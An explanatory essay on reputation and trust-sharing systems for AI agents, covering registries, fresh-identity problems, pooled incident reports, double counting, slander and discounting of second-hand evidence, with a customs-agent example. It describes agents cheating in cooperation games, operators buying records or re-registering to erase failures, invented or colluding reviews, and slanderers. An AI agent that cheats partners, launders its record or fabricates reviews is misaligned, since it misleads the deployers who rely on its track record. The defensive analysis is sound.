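An operator can buy an agent with a good record, since reviews in the ERC-8004 registry stay with the agent's token when its owner sells it. The contract clears only the agent's payment address, so that customers don't keep paying the seller. The blockchain shows the date of the transfer, so a careful reader could ignore reviews from before the sale. But if the seller hands over the key to its wallet, or sells the company that owns the agent, the registry won't show any transfer.

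*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would make identities impossible to transfer. This would prevent open sales of records, but people could still sell keys or companies. It would also block some ordinary transfers. For example, Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 new identities on Base and sent 6,909 of them to separate addresses, apparently to distribute them to users.

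Allowing owners to sell their names can even encourage good behaviour. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by Steven Tadelis. In one, names pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative, though still useful. In the other, an owner who plans to leave the market has a reason to behave well until then, because a good name will sell for more.

Another approach is to make sure that the buyer gets the agent along with its name. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for transferring the private data behind an agent's abilities together with its token, in a way that others can verify. The buyer could still change the agent after the transfer.

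### Why free new names make everyone distrust newcomers

If registering again costs almost nothing, an operator with a bad record can do that instead of buying a good one. Friedman and Resnick showed that the ability to start over this way harms honest newcomers too. In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two members who cooperate get 1 point each. A member who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Two members who cheat each other get nothing. After every round, some members leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

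When names are permanent, members can treat newcomers well and punish cheats in the next round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But if new names are free, a member can cheat for an extra point and come back as a newcomer. Cheating is then worthwhile unless the member loses at least as much by starting again as it gained by cheating.

Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues". Newcomers always cooperate with established members, who sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round. Established members then have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and each newcomer loses an average of 1.05 points. An established member who starts again as a newcomer also loses the chance to cheat newcomers in that round, worth 0.06 points. Since a member has a 90% chance of remaining for the next round, the expected loss from starting again is 0.9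 × 1.11 ≈ 1 point, which cancels the gain from cheating.

Distrusting newcomers lowers the community's average payoff, by about 5% in the example, because established members gain only half of what newcomers lose. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better if the community is large and members occasionally make mistakes. For example, a community of 1,000 might agree to distrust newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated. If each member cheats by accident 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 would have no cheating, so members would still distrust newcomers almost all the time.

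A new customs agent could start on worse terms by charging less or letting the marketplace hold back more of its payment. It could also start with small jobs, but in the model this is less efficient because established members don't gain what the newcomer loses. However, the model assumes that all members are equally capable and that reputation serves only to discourage cheating. Deployers also need to find out how good an agent is, which they could do by giving it small jobs and checking all of the work. A slow start may therefore be more useful for AI agents than the model suggests.

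Friedman and Resnick give an example of a problem with charging for new names. Rich members in the example care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do, so a fee high enough to stop the rich from cheating and starting again under new names would keep the poor out.

One proposal is for an intermediary to give each person only one special identifier per community, unconnected to their real name. Members would cooperate with people who used these identifiers and distrust everyone else. A technique called a blind signature would let the intermediary certify an identifier without seeing it, much as signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside leaves a signature on the letter. The intermediary would know who had an identifier but have no list matching owners to identifiers for someone to steal. It might still guess a match if a person used a new identifier immediately, so people would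 have to wait a random amount of time before using one.

A registry for AI agents would have to give these identifiers to legal owners, because anyone can copy an agent. An owner could still get a second identifier by setting up another company. If all of an owner's agents shared one identifier, an error-prone customs agent would also damage the reputation of the owner's reliable tariff database.

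## What should organizations share: verdicts, evidence or nothing?

Shared scores often go wrong, but a deployer that published nothing, imported nothing and relied on its own tests would learn about dangerous agents much more slowly. Suppose the customs agent fails seriously in 2% of jobs, for instance by leaving hazardous goods off a declaration. A deployer that runs 30 jobs in a month has a 45% chance of seeing at least one serious failure (1 − 0.98³⁰). If ten such deployers pool the results of their 300 jobs, the chance rises to 99.8% (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰).

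The first failure comes after 50 jobs on average, which takes one deployer about seven weeks and ten deployers, between them, five days. If the ten share the news at once and all stop using the agent, they suffer one failure instead of the ten they would eventually suffer if each waited for its own before stopping.

Pooling also helps deployers tell a bad agent from an unlucky one. Suppose they would accept an agent that fails seriously in 0.5% of jobs.

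| | One deployer, 30 jobs, rejects after one failure | Ten deployers, 300 jobs, reject after four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting an agent that fails in 2% of jobs | 45% | 85% |
| Chance of rejecting an agent that fails in 0.5% of jobs | 14% | 7% |

These figures assume that everyone uses the same version of the agent, gives it similar work and recognizes a serious failure. If only one of the ten ships hazardous goods, this failure could happen in just 30 of the pooled jobs. But the other nine could not have discovered the weakness from their own jobs, and they might start shipping hazardous goods next year.

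Reid and colleagues recommend that organizations whose agents share an environment make incident reporting mandatory. A failure that spreads through several firms' agents may cause damage at only one firm, and the others wouldn't know about it without a report.

### Reputation among language-model agents

Some experimental evidence suggests that reputation helps groups of AI agents. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called RepuNet on groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The agents played three games in which cheating benefits the individual but hurts the group. One was the prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators get 3 points each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat paired with a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. In another, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving scheme. In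 the third, a trustee promised an investor a share of the proceeds and could then break the promise.

Under RepuNet, after an encounter, each agent wrote an assessment of its partner, gave it a score from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also gossip about the partner to another agent, which rated the gossip's credibility. The table shows the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds of five runs.

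| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Reputation made a large difference, but mostly because agents remembered their own dealings. Gossip, the part that resembles sharing between organizations, added only two to four percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs.

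Gossip may matter more when partners rarely meet again. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies self-interested agents who never face the same partner twice. It proves that if these agents can't share information, the only stable outcome is that nobody helps anybody. With public gossip, cooperation can last if agents care enough about the future, though it's also still stable for nobody to help. For example, if helping costs $1 and is worth $5 to the recipient, agents must value a payoff in the next round at least a fifth as much as one now. In experiments with eight language models, gossip increased cooperation, and agents used their own experience to filter out false reports. Labels of only "good" or "bad" couldn't fully replace written reports.

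Neither study closely resembles a customs registry. The games tested whether agents would cheat, while a deployer also needs to know whether an agent is competent. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, the researchers instructed half of the agents to be altruistic, which made cooperation easier to start. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, which is worrying if organizations share mainly to warn each other.

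### Four ways to share

Organizations can work together without sharing judgements. In the design of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), two organizations exchange only public keys, which let each verify the other's signatures. Each keeps its own rules, log and list of approved software. The paper's simulation ran all eight organizations in one process with a shared log, so it didn't test real separation.

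A second possibility is to share scores. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) defines a signed "ReputationSnapshot" that carries a score between organizations. The snapshot includes the scale, the issuer and an expiry date, which would prevent some of the confusion on ERC-8004. But it has no field for how many jobs the score is based on, or how many of those jobs the issuer observed itself.

Organizations could instead share a record of each job, labeled with its source. In *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), each interaction produces a record with two signatures that anyone can check, and readers decide how to act on it.

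Finally, each deployer could record its own judgement before it sees anyone else's. It could publish a digital fingerprint of its verdict, then reveal the verdict once everyone's fingerprints are in. If it changed the verdict in between, the verdict would no longer match the fingerprint. This wouldn't catch deployers that had conferred beforehand, or one that had copied a score from another registry. Nobody seems to have tested this method among deployers of AI agents.

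| | No sharing | Scores | Labelled event records | Own judgement first, then sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of warning | Slow | Fast, but one failure barely moves a score | Fast, with details of what went wrong | Slow, unless serious incidents are exempt |
| Double counting | None | Likely, because readers can't see the overlap | Readers can remove exact copies | None at first, but later rounds need labels |
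| Herding | None | Strong | Weaker, though early reports can still sway later ones | None in the first round |
| Manipulation | An agent has to fool each deployer separately | Cheap | Harder if an independent party confirms events | Fake identities can submit judgements too |
| Confidentiality | Best | Good | Worst | Depends on what deployers share afterwards |

Scores are a poor way to pass on a warning. Under the beta system, an agent with 30 successes scores 0.97. If one of those jobs had been a serious failure, the agent would score 0.94, and few readers would notice the difference. An organization that shared an event record instead could report that the agent left lithium batteries off a declaration.

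Waiting for everyone's judgement also delays warnings. If ten deployers each spend a month on 30 jobs before they share results, the agent in the example will on average have failed six times. Serious incidents therefore need to be exempt from the wait, even though an early alert may influence deployers that haven't finished their own tests.

### How event labels stop double counting

A label has to identify the job, for instance by combining a deployer code with a job number. Readers keep a list of the labels they have counted and skip any repeats.

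Suppose A runs ten jobs with the customs agent, and eight succeed. B copies A's records and adds five successes of its own. C also copies A's records and adds six successes and two failures. D hears from both B and C.

| | Successes | Failures | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's total | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| C's total | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| D adds the totals | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| D counts each label once | 19 | 4 | 23 |

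If D passes everything back to A, A recognizes its own ten jobs and adds only the 13 new ones. Copies no longer increase the count, so their loop gain is zero. This works only if B and C pass on the individual records. D couldn't tell from the two totals alone whether they covered 18 different jobs, 33, or a number in between.

D could also correct the totals if it knew who had copied whom. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, call this kind of double counting "data incest" and worked out how to remove it. Here D would add B's and C's totals and subtract A's once, which gives 27 − 8 = 19 successes and 6 − 2 = 4 failures. But Krishnamurthy and Hoiles proved that exact correction requires D to hear directly from everyone whose report appears in the calculation, so D can't make this correction if it knows A's results only through B and C.

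Krishnamurthy and Hoiles also looked at how often double counting might arise among people. In 1,658 trials, pairs of students judged which of two groups of circles was larger on average, seeing each other's previous answers as they went. In 79% of trials, a student's answer could have influenced the partner and then come back as apparent confirmation. In 21% of trials, this pattern occurred and somebody also changed an answer. The students hadn't recorded their private impressions, so the researchers couldn't establish that double counting caused the changes.

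### Invented events and shared blind spots

Labels don't show that an event happened. Xiong and colleagues found that ERC-8004 reviews almost never come with evidence of a job, and an attacker could give each of a thousand invented jobs a different label. Requiring two signatures doesn't help if the signers collude. An honest pair can also produce a biased record, because an agent has little reason to sign an account of its own failure.

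Signatures from someone outside the deal are better evidence. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. For a customs declaration, that service would be the customs office's computer system. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt without the office's key. Figuera acknowledges that an agent can avoid leaving receipts by not calling the service, that services could collude with operators, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A receipt also shows only that the office accepted the declaration, and the office might still find an error in an audit two years later.

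If the freight company and the customs office report the same rejected declaration under separate labels, readers will count it twice. Readers also can't tell from labels whether organizations share a blind spot, as when ten deployers use checking software that misses the same kind of error.

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working service that stores each rating with the evidence behind it. Agents use it to rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn limits the effect of any single rating, so one report of the worst possible behaviour lowers an unrated tool's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. But in simulations where some agents gave all their honest peers a score of zero, the system worked well only while these slanderers were in the minority. As they approached half of the group, nearly all the honest agents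 got bad reputations.

Chard and colleagues also simulated what happens when agents act on the ratings. They measured how well the system identified agents that always gave wrong answers, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher-rated partners. It fell to 0.07 when they refused partners without a good enough rating, because they didn't use the bad agents often enough to gather evidence against them.

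Warnings in Cairn were also harder to find than praise. When Chard and colleagues searched its real records by task, the tool an agent had used for that task appeared in the top five results only 34% of the time if most of its reports were negative, and 72% otherwise. Descriptions of failures apparently resemble the original task less than descriptions of successes do. A deployer that searches for a customs agent and finds no complaints may therefore have missed some.

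Ratings in Cairn lose half their weight every three days. After two weeks, a rating has 4% of its original weight, which is too little to judge an agent that rarely fails.

### How much should second-hand reports count?

A deployer that can't verify other organizations' reports can give them less weight than its own observations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, built such a rule into RAPS, a system in which language-model agents find partners without a central controller. Each agent keeps a count of every other agent's failures and successes, starting from one of each, as in the beta system. It checks its partners' work itself and can also ask witnesses for their first-hand counts. For each witness it accepts, it multiplies the reported counts by a discount *ω* between 0 and 1 and adds them to its own:

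new failures = own failures + *ω* × reported failures,

and likewise for successes.

Suppose the freight company has seen two failures in 20 jobs, so its counts are 3 and 19. An importer has seen three failures in 30 jobs and reports counts of 4 and 28. If *ω* is 0.1, the company adds 0.4 failures and 2.8 successes. (The rule also gradually reduces the weight of old evidence, which this example ignores.)

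Before accepting a report, the company compares the reported failure rate with its own estimate. It divides the difference by the combined standard deviation of the two rates and treats the report as suspect if the result is too large. If the importer had instead reported 15 failures in 30 jobs, its rate would be 50% against the company's 14%. The difference is 3.2 standard deviations, so with a limit of 2 the company would reject the report unless it already trusted the importer. This check protects the company against slander, but it could also make the company ignore an honest importer that was the first to see the agent handle hazardous goods.

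Li and colleagues' rule discounts each report but doesn't limit the total, so second-hand evidence can overwhelm first-hand evidence, although they state that it can't. A hundred importers with the same record would add 40 failures and 280 successes to the company's own 3 and 19. If the company asked the same importer again after every job, it would add the importer's whole record each time. But witnesses report only what they saw themselves, so second-hand evidence doesn't keep circulating.

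A limit on the total amount of second-hand evidence would close the gap. For example, the company could scale it all down to the equivalent of ten jobs, so that its own record would count for more once it had run more than ten. But it would then lose most of the benefit of pooling, since 300 jobs with six serious failures would shrink to ten jobs with a fifth of a failure. It makes more sense to limit only unconfirmed reports and give full weight to events with reliable receipts.

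On a general-knowledge exam, a group of two honest and three malicious agents got 83% of questions right with RAPS's reputation system and 33% without it. Li and colleagues didn't test the second-hand rule separately, so the improvement may have come mostly from agents checking each other's work. That would help explain why RAPS still worked with a malicious majority, whereas Cairn, which pools everyone's ratings, failed when slanderers made up about half the group.

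### Checking claims instead of reputations

A deployer doesn't need to rely on reputation for anything it can check directly. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre announced in November 2026, wants to make more claims checkable. In its main example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier, and a possible supplier's agent claims that its product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The records that would prove this are confidential, and the two firms have never dealt with each other. Today a human auditor might inspect the records, but CCTI considers this too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

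CCTI plans to use digital attestations to tie data to its source, then build proofs that reveal only the answer to a question about that data. For example, a supplier could prove that it holds more than $1 million in cash without showing its bank balance. The centre hypothesizes that such proofs will let AI agents reach agreements that people, or AI agents without cryptography, could not. It has a £2.4 million grant from *Scaling Trust*, a programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency that is spending nearly £50 million through it on secure coordination between AI agents. ARIA also plans an arena in which agents will run small businesses that sell real products, so the programme may eventually produce evidence on whether the idea works.

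Proofs of this kind could replace some uses of a trust score. The customs agent could prove that it holds a licence, runs a particular software version and has this month's tariff tables. It couldn't prove in advance that it will handle an unusual shipment correctly, so the freight company would still need a record of past work. A proof is also only as reliable as the data behind it. If the supplier's emissions meter reads too low, the claim will be false even though the proof is mathematically valid.

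### Legal and commercial obstacles

The records that are most useful to other deployers also reveal the most. A full account of a failed declaration might show what the freight company ships, for whom and at what price. Even without the company's name, a competitor could learn a lot from it if only one firm sends batteries through a particular port. Figuera's receipts avoid this by storing fingerprints of the data, and each receipt is encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read it. But other deployers learn nothing unless the owner tells them, and an owner has little reason to disclose failures.

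Records may also contain personal data, such as the name and address of someone importing furniture. Reid and colleagues point out that the sender can't take data back once another organization has it. They suggest that agents work with placeholders and that separate software fill in only the details a recipient is entitled to see. Permanent public logs are a particular problem in Europe, where people can in some circumstances demand that an organization erase their data. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles suggest splitting the work so that one administrator sees only who influenced whom and another sees only the ratings.

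A developer that loses business because of a report it considers false might sue the publisher. The publisher can usually defend itself by proving the report true, but it needs good records. Publishing only a score may be safer, since US courts have often treated credit ratings as protected opinion, but readers learn less from a score. US law also partly shields credit bureaus and the companies that supply their data from defamation claims by consumers, unless they spread false information out of malice or to cause harm. No similar protection seems to exist for reports about AI agents. Organizations that publish warnings face most of the risk of a lawsuit, which gives them another reason to share only praise.

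Competition law limits how deployers can act together on shared information. If ten rivals agreed to drop every agent with a score below 80, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott, particularly if they made up most of the market or sold competing agents. Sharing facts and letting each deployer decide is safer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to circulate lists of customers who were behind on their payments, noting that the government had shown no agreement about how to treat those customers. Sharing records that include prices or sales volumes carries a separate risk because competitors could use them to coordinate.

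### Matching the method to the stakes

Whether a deployer should run its own tests depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a $500 trial reduces the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point. If a failure costs $20, the trial saves 20 cents on average, and the deployer should rely on a shared score instead. If a failure costs $100,000, the trial saves $1,000 on average and is worth running.

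Scores are usually good enough for cheap, reversible work, such as looking up a tariff code. The deployer should still cap its total spending, because ten thousand bad one-cent lookups would cost $100. Zhang and colleagues warn that software can put an unlimited amount at risk if it turns a public score directly into a payment decision, because the score doesn't limit spending.

For decisions with serious or irreversible consequences, such as letting an agent file declarations for hazardous goods, deployers have more reason to record their own judgements first and then share labelled events. The extra tests and delay cost money, but without them a shared error could harm all the deployers at once. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organization set a policy on which outside agents it will deal with, how high the stakes can be, what checks it requires first, and when it will withdraw.

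Organizations should still report serious incidents immediately, and other deployers can treat the reports as a reason to test the agent. After an alert about lithium batteries, each deployer could stop using the agent for battery shipments and give it ten old battery declarations with known answers. If the agent gets half of such declarations wrong, the chance that it passes all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If a rival invented the incident, the agent misses a few days of battery shipments.
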